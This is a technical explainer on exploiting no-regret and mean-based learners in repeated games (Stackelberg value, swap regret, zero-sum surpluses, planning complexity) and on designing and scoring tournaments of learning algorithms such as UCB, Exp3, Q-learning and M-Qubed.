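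The Stackelberg value V is the most a player can earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy and keeping to it, when the other player best responds and breaks any ties in the first player's favour. In Shoham and colleagues' game, the row player earns 2 in equilibrium and 3 by committing to Up, but can earn more by committing to a mixed strategy. Against Up, the column player earns 0 from Left and 2 from Right; against Down, 1 from Left and 0 from Right. If the row player chooses Up with probability 1/3, the column player earns an average of 2/3 from either column and so breaks the tie by choosing Right. The row player then earns 3 with Up and 4 with Down, or 11/3 on average.

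*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimizer can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner. In this example, the optimizer can choose Up with probability 0.35, which makes Right better than Left for the learner by 0.05 per round. A learner with external regret R can then choose Left in at most R/0.05 rounds, so the optimizer's average approaches 3.65. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives counterexamples showing that the guarantee fails against two or more learners.

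An optimizer can earn V against any opponent that learns to best respond, so it exploits a learner's algorithm only when it earns more than V. In a zero-sum game, V is the value of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, V is 0.3 because L is the best response to every strategy.

### Mean-based learning

Let Gₐ be the total payoff that action a would have earned so far against the opponent's recorded actions, and let T be the total number of rounds. A learner is mean-based if, for some κ that goes to zero as T grows, it plays a with probability at most κ whenever Gₐ is more than κT below another action's total.

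Exp3 fits this definition because the ratio between two actions' weights is exp(ηD), where D is the difference between their estimated totals and η is the step size, normally of order 1/√T. In a match of a million rounds with η = 0.001, an action whose estimated total is 10,000 behind the leader's, or 1% of the number of rounds, has e⁻¹⁰ times the leader's weight, about 0.005%. The variance of the estimates, given earlier, is of order T^(3/2), so typical errors are of order T^(3/4). This is about 3% of the number of rounds in a million-round match, and the percentage shrinks as T grows. Deng and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Braverman and colleagues that common versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

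Tsallis-INF behaves similarly when it sees all payoffs. By the formula given earlier, in round t it plays an action whose total payoff is D below the best action's with probability at most 4t/D². UCB is not mean-based.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which an optimizer can earn more than V per round against every mean-based learner. The optimizer chooses the row, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

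| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner's best response is Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If the probability is at most 1/2, the optimizer's expected payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

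Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals of Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
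| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

In the first half, Left builds up a small lead while Mid falls far behind. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 500 rounds and the learner abandons it. The learner's best response is now Mid, but Mid takes all 5,000 rounds to make up its deficit. Until then, the learner plays Right and the optimizer earns 2 per round.

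The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, although V is 0. In the proof, the 0.1 in the table shrinks as the match gets longer, and its average approaches 1. The learner has no external regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 4,500, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 4,500 rounds when the learner played Right.

Exp3 follows this pattern closely only in long matches. With the recommended exploration rate for 10,000 rounds, Left's weight after the first half is only about three times Right's, so the learner often plays Right against Top, and the optimizer loses 2 each time. By a rough calculation, noise also shifts when Mid overtakes Right by about 2,000 rounds, or 20% of the match. If Mid overtakes Right early, the optimizer loses 2 per round until it stops playing Bottom. In a match of a million rounds, the shift is about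 66,000 rounds, or 7% of the match.

### Why two actions are not enough, and how low swap regret protects a learner

Swap regret compares a two-action learner's past play with three alternatives: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two alternatives, so low external regret implies low swap regret. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has low swap regret, the optimizer can average at most V per round in the long run.

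The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Suppose α is the frequencies of the optimizer's actions in the rounds where the learner played b. If b is a best response to α, the definition of V implies that the optimizer averaged at most V in those rounds. If b is not a best response, another action would have earned the learner more in those rounds, and low swap regret allows only a small share of such rounds. In the three-action game, Right was not a best response in the rounds where the learner played it, because the optimizer always played Bottom in those rounds.

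A learner also needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than VT against it. Their construction gives the optimizer 2^m actions when the learner has m, so it doesn't show that the learner is vulnerable in any particular small game.

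UCB can be exploited even with two actions because it is not a no-regret learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an optimizer that predicts each of UCB1's moves can exploit it by playing L when UCB1 is about to play L, and mixing 60% H with 40% L when UCB1 is about to play H. UCB1's average payoffs are then about 0.36 for H and 0.3 for L, so it keeps favoring H. Over a million rounds, the optimizer earns about 0.76 per round, more than twice V.

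Hartline points to a reduction by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. It runs m copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In each round, copy i proposes a mixed strategy qᵢ, and the learner plays the probabilities p that satisfy

pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢⱼ for every action j.

Drawing an action from p is then equivalent to drawing i from p and following copy i's proposal. Copy i receives the payoffs multiplied by pᵢ, and the copies' external regrets add up to the learner's swap regret.

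With full feedback, Mansour and colleagues give a rate of √(Tm ln m) for swap regret, compared with √(T ln m) for external regret. The cost under bandit feedback follows from applying the usual proof for loss-based Exp3 to each copy. For payoffs between 0 and 1, expected swap regret is at most

(m ln m)/η + ηmT/2.

The best step size gives a bound of m√(2T ln m), which is √m times Exp3's bound on external regret. With three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 889, compared with 513 for Exp3. With ten actions, it is 3.2 times Exp3's bound. The learner must also solve a system of m linear equations in every round.

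### Two sources of surplus in zero-sum games

Over T rounds of a zero-sum game, the optimizer can earn at most T times the game's value plus the learner's external regret. Its average advantage over a no-regret learner therefore tends to zero as T grows, although a total advantage of order √T can still decide a close match. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) traces this advantage to two sources. Its theory covers learners with full feedback and a constant step size η, including exponential weights and methods with the Tsallis regulariser.

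The optimizer can collect a passive surplus by playing its equilibrium strategy throughout. Suppose one of the learner's actions is worse than its best response by δ. With exponential weights, the probability of this action falls roughly like exp(−ηδt), so the learner plays it about 1/(ηδ) times in expectation. It loses δ each time, so its total loss from the action is about 1/η, whatever the size of δ. With N such actions, the surplus is of order N/η. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives a more exact result for the continuous-time version of exponential weights. If k of the learner's m actions are best responses, the surplus approaches ln(m/k)/η. With four actions, two best responses and η = 0.01, this is about 69.

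In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every action is a best response to the equilibrium strategy, so there is no passive surplus. The optimizer can still earn an active surplus because the learner reacts one round late. Suppose the optimizer repeats Rock, Scissors, Paper against exponential weights with learning rate η. After Rock, the learner shifts slightly towards Paper, which loses to Scissors. After Scissors, Rock has the highest total payoff, so the learner favours Rock, which loses to Paper. At the end of each cycle the totals are equal again, and the optimizer has earned about η. Over 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, it earns about 33. In general, the active surplus over T rounds is of order ηT. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that it is available with high probability in games with random payoffs, although the constant in their guarantee is tiny.

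Ignoring constants, the passive surplus is 1/η and the active surplus is ηT, so a larger step size η reduces the first and increases the second. With T = 10,000, both are 100 at η = 0.01. At η = 0.1, the passive surplus is 10 and the active surplus is 1,000, and at η = 0.001 these values are reversed. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives η = T^(−1/2) and a surplus of order √T. This step size is also the usual choice for minimising the learner's regret bound.

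Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then tested learners that see only their own payoffs. They ran 500 matches of 5,000 rounds for each setting, with three regularisers and five step sizes. In a game with four learner actions and in a random 30×30 game, the optimizer's median surplus was positive and larger for smaller step sizes, as the passive theory predicts. Alternating between two strategies did not clearly increase the surplus in either game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the median stayed near zero whether or not the optimizer alternated.

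It is unclear whether bandit feedback removes the active surplus or noise hides it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis slightly favour the noise explanation. Their experiment could not have settled the question for Rock-Paper-Scissors at η = T^(−1/2). Their alternating strategies stay close to even randomisation, and against exponential weights with full feedback they would gain about ηT/27, or 2.6 points. That is less than the standard error of the median over 500 matches, which is about 3 points. Playing Rock, Scissors, Paper in a cycle would be a stronger test because its predicted gain is nine times as large.

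### How hard it is to plan against a learner

Planning is easy for the optimizer in a zero-sum game. If it best responds to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round, it earns at least the value of the game. Since no plan can beat the value by more than the learner's regret, this rule earns within that regret of what the best possible plan would earn. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) state this result in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* and contrast it with general-sum games.

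In a general-sum game, the optimizer may have to give up payoff now to change the learner's later responses. Deng and colleagues describe this as a steering problem. Against a mean-based learner, the state is the total payoff each of the learner's actions would have earned so far, and the optimizer chooses a path through these states. Only differences between totals matter, so with three learner actions the path lies in a plane. They conjectured that an optimal path needs only a few straight segments, but left open how to compute one.

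Assos and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding the optimizer's best plan is computationally hard against fictitious play, which always plays a best response to the opponent's past action frequencies. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always determine whether the optimizer can earn T or at most T − 1. This left open whether an efficient algorithm could find a nearly optimal plan. In 2025, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved that, against Hedge, it is hard even to find a plan whose payoff is within a certain constant per round of the best.

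Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this hardness result in 2026 to every deterministic mean-based learner with full feedback whose κ shrinks fast enough. The problem stays hard even if the optimizer may use mixed strategies and has to compete only with the best sequence of single actions. Their proof turns a graph into a game. The optimizer activates a vertex by raising the total of a matching learner action, and then earns 1 per round while the learner plays that action. Each edge has another learner action, whose total rises when the optimizer activates either endpoint. If the optimizer activates both, this action's total becomes the highest and the optimizer stops earning. To profit, the optimizer therefore has to find a large set of vertices with no edges between them, and even approximating the size of the largest such set is NP-hard.

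These worst-case results are for specially constructed games whose size grows with the length of the match. They offer little protection in a game with three actions, where an opponent can try many schedules. Not knowing how the learner responds may be a bigger obstacle for the opponent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Brown and colleagues on opponents that must discover this during play. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds they need to find a nearly optimal commitment grows exponentially with their number of actions.

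### Limiting losses while exploiting weak opponents

An optimizer cannot exploit a player who always uses an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game, but that player may also gain nothing from a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for symmetric zero-sum games, where the value is 0, that loses at most a constant amount in expectation and can still gain in proportion to the number of rounds, T, against a weak opponent. The algorithm requires the equilibrium strategy and T as inputs, but its only feedback is its own payoffs.

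1. Play the equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − α and follow a no-regret algorithm similar to Exp3 with probability α. Start with α = 1/R, where R is a bound on that algorithm's regret.
2. Estimate from the observed payoffs how much the best single action would have earned beyond the equilibrium strategy.
3. When this estimate exceeds 2R, double α, up to a maximum of 1, and restart the no-regret algorithm and the estimate.

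For payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner can lose at most 1 relative to the equilibrium strategy in the first phase, and this limit doubles with each new phase. The rule for leaving a phase ensures that the learner has gained at least as much in that phase as it risked. For example, after gaining 1, 2 and 4 in the first three phases, it risks 8 in the fourth, so its overall expected loss is at most 1.

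The guarantee requires the equilibrium strategy to use every action with at least some minimum probability δ. The learner can then get information about all actions by playing the equilibrium, without taking risks. If the safe strategy were a single action, the learner could learn about the others only by taking risks, and Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Lattimore that constant risk is then incompatible with low regret. When the equilibrium leaves out some actions, the algorithm can ignore them, but it then misses any mistakes it could exploit only with those actions. The proof of linear gains also assumes that the opponent's strategies do not react to the learner.

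Müller and colleagues tested a version for sequential games on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in five runs of 1,000 rounds each. It lost nothing against the equilibrium strategy and won money from an ordinary no-regret learner. Against two opponents that made systematic mistakes, it at first earned about as much as the equilibrium strategy and later exploited them almost as well as possible.

With the settings in the theorem, this change can come very late. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player who chooses Scissors 60% of the time, R is 445 for a match of 10,000 rounds, and the first phase alone lasts about 4,400 rounds. By a rough calculation, the learner earns less than 20 points in total, compared with about 4,000 for always playing Rock. In a match of a million rounds, the learner takes about 580,000 rounds to reach α = 1, so it earns at most about half as much as always playing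 Rock. The algorithm suits long matches in which avoiding losses matters more than exploiting mistakes quickly.

### A test procedure

The tester should run the learner against scripted opponents for 10,000, 100,000 and a million rounds, retuning it for each length if its settings depend on the number of rounds, T. The following scripts test for the weaknesses described above.

| Scripted opponent | Game | V per round | Weakness it tests |
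|---|---|---|---|
| Plays its equilibrium strategy throughout | Zero-sum game in which some learner actions are not best responses | Value of the game | Slow elimination of bad actions |
| Repeats Rock, Scissors, Paper | Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0 | Delayed reactions |
| Best responds to the learner's current strategy | Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0 | Predictable play |
| Plays Top, then Bottom | Three-action game above | 0 | Slow response to a change of phase |
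| Matches a predicted L, and answers a predicted H with H 60% of the time | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.3 | Misleading averages |

An opponent that predicts the learner needs access to the learner's current probabilities or, if the learner is deterministic, as UCB is, a synchronised copy of it. For the opponent that switches from Top to Bottom, the tester should try several switching points and also let the opponent stop playing Bottom once the learner switches to Mid. In other general-sum games that matter to the designer, searching over schedules with two or three phases is a reasonable substitute for finding the optimal plan.

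In each match, the tester should record both players' actions and payoffs and, where possible, the probabilities from which they drew their actions. Expected payoffs calculated from these probabilities are less noisy than the actual payoffs. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, luck alone gives the total payoff over 10,000 rounds a standard deviation of about 82, more than twice the 33 points that the three-move cycle should gain. The tester can then calculate the opponent's surplus (its total payoff minus VT) and the learner's external and swap regret.

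How the surplus grows with match length matters more than its size in one match. When the match becomes ten times as long, a surplus of order √T grows about 3.2 times, while one proportional to T grows tenfold. In a zero-sum game, growth of order √T is an ordinary result of learning. If the surplus per round instead levels off above zero as matches get longer, the opponent is exploiting the learner.

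The learner's swap regret per round should then also level off above zero. If swap regret per round goes to zero while the surplus per round does not, the tester has probably miscalculated V or the regret, since Deng and colleagues' theorem rules out that combination.

A learner that passes may still be vulnerable to a schedule the tester did not try. High swap regret per round is a warning even when the scripted opponent gained nothing, because Mansour and colleagues' result implies that an optimizer could gain from the same behaviour in some other game. If the designer expects such opponents, a learner with low swap regret is safer, though its regret bound is larger by a factor of √m.

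## Running a tournament scored by cumulative return

In a round-robin tournament, every learner plays every other learner in a set of games, and the one with the highest total payoff wins. Researchers ran three large tournaments of repeated matrix games between 2007 and 2010. Fictitious play won the first, Q-learning the second and an algorithm called M-Qubed the third. The winner can change with the organiser's choice of games, players, information players receive, match length, parameter settings, ranking rule or statistical test.

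### Two early tournaments

Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, used 57 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 and the players disagree about which is best. Nine algorithms played 1,000 rounds of each game in both roles, against each other and against themselves. Fictitious play won with an average of 3.014 per round. Saby, a learner that assumes its opponent reacts consistently to Saby's previous move, came second with 3.003. A player that always used a Nash strategy came sixth with 2.906, and random play came last with 2.388. Over 20 repetitions, the top two scores had standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004, so luck is unlikely to explain even the small gap between them.

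*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) tested 11 algorithms on 600 games from 13 families, with 2 to 10 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Q-learning's average payoff was 0.714. It keeps a running estimate of each action's value, usually plays the one with the highest estimate, and ignores the opponent. RVσ(t), which gradually shifts probability towards better-paying actions, averaged 0.710. The difference was not significant, but both did significantly better than the other nine, including several designed specifically for games. Q-learning also had the lowest external regret, 0.008 per round, although RVσ(t) and another competitor have no-regret guarantees and Q-learning does not.

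Lipson had concluded from an earlier experiment in the same line of work that no algorithm was best on every measure and against every opponent (*Empirically evaluating multiagent reinforcement learning algorithms in repeated games*).

### Bouzy and Métivier's tournament

Bouzy and Métivier entered 12 players and gave each one the information it needs.

| Player | How it chooses | What it needs |
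|---|---|---|
| UCB | Highest average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty | Own payoffs |
| Exp3 | At random, favouring actions with high estimated totals | Own payoffs |
| Q-learning | Usually the action with the highest estimated value | Own payoffs |
| S | Keeps its action while the payoff meets an aspiration level | Own payoffs |
| M-Qubed | Q-learning that remembers the last round and can fall back on minimax | Payoff table |
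| Fictitious play | Best response to the opponent's past frequencies | Own payoffs and opponent's actions |
| Follow-the-leader | The action that would have earned the most so far | Payoffs of all actions |
| Regret matching | Switches to actions that would have done better than the current one, more often if the gain is larger | Payoffs of all actions |
| Bully | Repeats the action that pays it most if the opponent best responds | Payoff table |
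| Minimax | The strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff | Payoff table |
| Optimistic | Repeats the action with its highest possible payoff | Payoff table |
| Random | Every action equally often | Nothing |

In the main experiments, the players met in random 3×3 games with payoffs between −9 and 9, for 100,000 rounds per match. After each game, the player with the lowest total left the tournament if it was clearly behind the next lowest, or if the ranking had not changed for a long time. Bouzy and Métivier then removed its matches from the other players' scores and continued until one player remained. The table gives each player's rank and average payoff.

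| Player | General-sum | Common-payoff | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed | 1st, 4.532 | 2nd, 7.318 | 2nd, −0.011 |
| S | 2nd, 4.381 | 6th, 7.343 | 6th, −0.292 |
| UCB | 3rd, 4.450 | 9th, 7.272 | 7th, −0.181 |
| Fictitious play | 4th, 3.926 | 8th, 7.311 | 5th, −0.178 |
| Follow-the-leader | 5th, 3.878 | 4th, 7.312 | 4th, −0.217 |
| Exp3 | 6th, 3.969 | 1st, 7.340 | 1st, 0.011 |
| Bully | 7th, 4.032 | 3rd, 7.388 | 10th, −1.442 |
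| Regret matching | 8th, 3.497 | 7th, 7.309 | 9th, −1.035 |
| Q-learning | 9th, 3.328 | 10th, 7.111 | 8th, −0.218 |
| Minimax | 10th, 0.918 | 11th, 4.342 | 3rd, −0.069 |
| Random | 11th, −1.796 | 12th, 0.319 | 11th, −1.482 |
| Optimistic | 12th, −3.304 | 5th, 7.352 | 12th, −2.705 |

The averages cannot be compared across rows, because each covers only the opponents still in the tournament when that player left. S could therefore finish ahead of UCB with a lower average, and Bully could come third in common-payoff games with the highest average of all. In zero-sum games, the averages of Exp3 and M-Qubed are equal in size and opposite in sign because these were the last two players remaining.

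The averages also cover different games. In the common-payoff experiment, UCB left after 24 games, whereas Exp3 played 5,848. If the payoffs were whole numbers, all equally likely, the best cell of a 3×3 game would be worth 7.56 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The average over 24 games would then have a standard error of about 0.35 from the random choice of games alone. The 0.068 difference between UCB's 7.272 and Exp3's 7.340 therefore doesn't measure how much better Exp3 played.

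UCB also did better than its ninth place suggests, since its 7.272 is about 96% of the 7.56 that perfect coordination would earn. Fictitious play and follow-the-leader finished four places apart in these games, although they make nearly the same calculation. Fictitious play chooses the best response to the opponent's past frequencies, which is also the action that would have earned the most so far, and follow-the-leader chooses that action too.

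These rankings predate Tsallis-INF and most of the informed algorithms described earlier, and recent tournaments have studied narrower settings. Gaffney and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran a prisoner's dilemma tournament from the 1980s and confirmed that tit-for-tat won it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, compared pricing strategies based on Q-learning, UCB and large language models. They found that a Q-learner starting from random values can best respond to most of their UCB strategies, which casts doubt on UCB's competitiveness in that setting. Neither study repeats the comparison of UCB and Exp3 on random games.

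### Games

An algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of games. Tit-for-tat won the original prisoner's dilemma tournament, but a generalised version came eighth of nine in Airiau and colleagues' 57 games, where copying the opponent's last action often makes no sense. In the tournament of Zawadzki and colleagues, Q-learning was among the best algorithms in 10 of the 13 families of games. But in Grab the Dollar, the best were fictitious play and Determined, a relative of Bully that always plays its part of the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff.

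Drawing payoffs at random keeps the organiser's preferences out of the choice of games, but it produces a particular mix. If all payoffs are independent and never tie, about 79% of 3×3 general-sum games have a pure equilibrium, compared with 30% of zero-sum ones. Only one in 144 random 2×2 games is a prisoner's dilemma. A learner's rank over random games is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in pricing or any other specific application, and an organiser with an application in mind should generate games that resemble it.

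Bouzy and Métivier left open why Exp3 did so well in common-payoff and zero-sum games but not in general-sum ones. The following explanations are conjectures. Most of the random zero-sum games require mixed strategies, and Exp3 randomises, while UCB and fictitious play are largely predictable. In common-payoff games, nearly every learner came close to the maximum, so small advantages decided the order. Exp3 learns slowly, which may have helped it there by giving both players time to try many combinations of actions before settling on one.

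In general-sum games, the best outcome for both players may not be an equilibrium. Exp3 abandons any action that another action always beats, so it stops cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. S and M-Qubed, by contrast, come from research on social dilemmas, and two UCB learners can come to cooperate. If this difference explains why Exp3 falls behind, it should fall behind mainly in games where some pair of actions gives both players a higher payoff than any equilibrium does. An organiser could test this by scoring those games separately.

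The number of actions also affects the ranking. Bouzy and Métivier ran general-sum games with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 30 actions for up to a million rounds. UCB and S stayed near the top throughout, but M-Qubed ranked low with five or more actions. M-Qubed keeps a separate estimate for each of its actions after each possible outcome of the previous round. That makes 27 estimates with three actions and 27,000 with thirty, so a million-round match with thirty actions averages about 37 rounds per estimate.

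### Players

The weakest entrants can decide who wins a tournament. In the head-to-head scores that Airiau and colleagues published, fictitious play did especially well against tit-for-tat, earning 3.101 per round where Saby earned 2.989. Without the tit-for-tat player, Saby would have won by 3.005 to 3.003. Without the random player as well, it would have won by 3.020 to 3.004.

Airiau and colleagues also simulated populations of 10,000 agents who tended to copy successful algorithms. In a population of random, tit-for-tat, maximin and "best response to the last move" players, the best-response players took over completely. When 1% of the initial population played Nash strategies, the Nash players took over instead. Adding 1% of players using fictitious play to a mixture that already included Nash players drove the Nash players out.

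With all nine algorithms present, the population settled at 58.1% for a player designed to best respond to fictitious play, 21.8% for fictitious play itself and 20.1% for Saby. The most common algorithm had come only fourth in the ordinary tournament. Its success depends on many others using fictitious play.

An organiser should therefore choose players that represent the opponents a learner will actually meet, and avoid entering many variants of one algorithm. Two identical UCB learners can choose the same actions round after round, so matches between copies need particular care. Luo and colleagues redrew any pairing of a policy with itself or with the partner it had trained with, because such pairs could reach high prices through their shared history.

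### Information

When a tournament gives each player the information its algorithm needs, the results reflect differences in information as well as in algorithms. In Bouzy and Métivier's 100-round matches, fictitious play, follow-the-leader and regret matching took the first three places, and all three use information beyond their own payoffs. UCB and S later overtook them with less information, which is stronger evidence in their favour than the ranks alone. The same problem affects O'Donoghue and colleagues' finding that matrix UCB beat Exp3, because matrix UCB also used the opponent's actions.

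A fairer tournament separately ranks uninformed learners, informed learners and players who know the payoff table, but still lets them play each other. A designer whose learner will see only its own payoffs should compare it with other uninformed learners, but test it against every kind of opponent.

### Rounds per match

Bouzy and Métivier replayed 100 random general-sum games at lengths from 100 rounds to 3 million, this time without removing any players. UCB led at 10,000 rounds, M-Qubed at 300,000 and UCB again at a million. Exp3 climbed to fifth at 300,000 rounds and then fell to eighth. When they removed the weakest players one at a time, most ranks settled after about 30,000 rounds, with M-Qubed first.

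Even in the simple games of Airiau and colleagues, fictitious play took about 200 rounds to move permanently ahead of Saby. More recently, *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* reported that in games with large gaps between payoffs, Tsallis-INF had the lowest regret for the first 1,000 rounds, but algorithms that explore and then eliminate bad actions overtook it later.

The organiser must also choose which rounds to score. Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match for 100,000 rounds but scored only the last 10,000, so low rewards during early learning did not affect the results. Suppose one learner earns 0.4 per round for 20,000 rounds and 0.7 after that, while another earns 0.68 throughout. The first wins on the last 10,000 rounds but loses on cumulative return, because it averages only 0.64 over the whole match. Q-learning's victory is therefore evidence of how well it played after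 90,000 rounds of learning, and another algorithm could have won on cumulative return.

If the number of rounds in the real application is uncertain, the organiser should record scores at several points in each match, for example after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. Learners whose settings depend on the horizon, such as the original Exp3, need a separate match for each length.

### Tuning

Bouzy and Métivier chose parameters by entering several copies of an algorithm with different settings in the same kind of tournament. For example, six copies of Q-learning competed alongside the other players, and the copy with a discount factor of 0.95 did best. This method favours settings that suit these opponents, and the extra copies change the pool of players. Results from a later tournament against the same opponents will therefore tend to overstate how well the algorithm does elsewhere.

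The parameters used in a tournament can differ greatly from those in the theory. For payoffs between −9 and 9, the standard UCB1 bonus is √(648 ln t/n), but Bouzy and Métivier used √(100 ln t/n), about 39% of that size. In the notation of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi this is α = 0.62, below the range for which they prove a regret bound. The UCB that came third was therefore greedier than the version in the theorems.

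Exp3's γ was 0.001. If its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this value suits matches of about two million rounds, whereas the recommended value for 100,000 rounds is 0.0044. If Exp3 receives the raw payoffs instead, the same γ makes its weights change 18 times as fast.

Q-learning's settings may also have contributed to its low rank. It gave each new payoff a weight of 1/t in round t, so if it first tried an action in round 1,000, its estimate for that action moved only 0.1% of the way towards the payoff it received.

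Zawadzki and colleagues took most settings from earlier papers, which creates the opposite problem. GIGA-WoLF, another gradient method, kept the settings its designer had chosen to produce smooth curves. RVσ(t) did very badly with its published settings, so the researchers picked more aggressive ones by hand, and the algorithm then came second.

Learning rates alone can reverse a result. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) found this in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* when they compared a standard multiplicative-weights learner with a low-swap-regret learner. They built the low-swap-regret learner with the reduction described in the previous section, which slows learning by dividing the payoffs among several copies. In one experiment, the two learners bid for an item worth 1 to each, and the higher bidder paid the lower bid. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds.

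| Learning rates (standard, low-swap-regret) | Standard learner earns | Low-swap-regret learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.1, 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

In both cases, the faster learner won because it was the first to learn to bid the full value, which leaves the other learner nothing to gain. Xu and colleagues meant the second pair of rates to equalise the learning speeds, but with 20 possible bids the rates overcorrected.

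Organisers should give every algorithm the same number of settings to try, tune on one set of games and opponents, and report results on another. Testing a few nearby settings shows whether the ranking depends on the exact values chosen.

### Ranking rule

Total payoff and head-to-head victories can give opposite rankings. In *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2018) played UCB, S and a greedy player against each other and themselves in 1,000 random games. The greedy player knows the payoff table and assumes that its opponent will repeat its last action. It earned more than UCB and S in their direct matches, but it came last overall because it earned only about 3.1 against a copy of itself. UCB had the highest total and would still have won without the matches between copies, but the greedy player would then have passed S.

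Similarly, Bully beat every other player head to head in the tournament of Airiau and colleagues but came fifth overall. A designer who wants high payoffs should ignore head-to-head victories in general-sum games, because a player can win a match by lowering both players' payoffs.

Removing the weakest players one at a time reduces their influence but gives a different ranking from the total score. Applying this rule to the head-to-head scores of Airiau and colleagues moves the player designed to best respond to fictitious play from fourth to first, and fictitious play from first to third. Discounting weak players makes sense if people will stop using bad algorithms, but not if the learner will keep meeting them.

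Another approach is to treat the tournament as a game in which each player chooses an algorithm and the payoffs are the average scores. Zawadzki and colleagues resampled their results to produce different versions of this game, and found that both players choosing Q-learning was an equilibrium in 90.2% of them. Luo and colleagues rank strategies by NE-regret, which is how much less a strategy earns than the equilibrium strategies do against opponents who play the equilibrium mixture.

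In one pricing game, a seller had higher costs than its rival. The strategy with the best average against all opponents started with competitive prices and adapted quickly. Against the equilibrium mixture, it earned 0.014 less per round than the equilibrium strategies, and this shortfall is its NE-regret. The equilibrium strategies started with high prices, adapted slowly, and ranked fourth and seventh on the simple average. The simple average is appropriate if all the tested opponents are equally likely in practice, and NE-regret if opponents choose their algorithms well.

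Organisers can also penalise players for being exploitable. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* combines a player's average return against a population of bots with the most that any of those bots wins from it. This second measure can substantially underestimate how exploitable a player is. When the researchers trained new opponents to exploit each bot, the most successful opponent already in the population had won, on average, only 75.2% as much from that bot as the most successful new one. A tournament should therefore supplement, not replace, the scripted opponents in the previous section.

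### Statistical tests

Zawadzki and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. For each algorithm, they drew 6,600 of its 13,200 results at random, with replacement, computed the average, and repeated this 2,500 times. They treated two algorithms as different if the ranges containing the middle 95% of their averages did not overlap. The spread of their results implies an interval of at least ±0.006 around each average, so this test could not have distinguished Q-learning's 0.714 from RVσ(t)'s 0.710.

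A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because both algorithms played the same games against the same opponents. For each game, the organiser averages each algorithm's scores over opponents and roles, takes the difference between the two averages, and then resamples the 600 differences. Each algorithm had 22 results per game, and these tend to be similar, so the organiser resamples whole games rather than individual results.

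For a fixed number of matches, playing more games gives a more precise estimate of a learner's average score than repeating the same ones. Suppose the variance of a learner's score is 4 between games and 1 between repetitions of the same match. With one match in each of 100 games, the variance of the average is (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. With ten matches in each of ten games, it is 4/10 + 1/100 = 0.41. Zawadzki and colleagues prove this advantage in general and therefore ran every match once. Repetitions are still needed to find out how a randomised learner behaves in a particular game.

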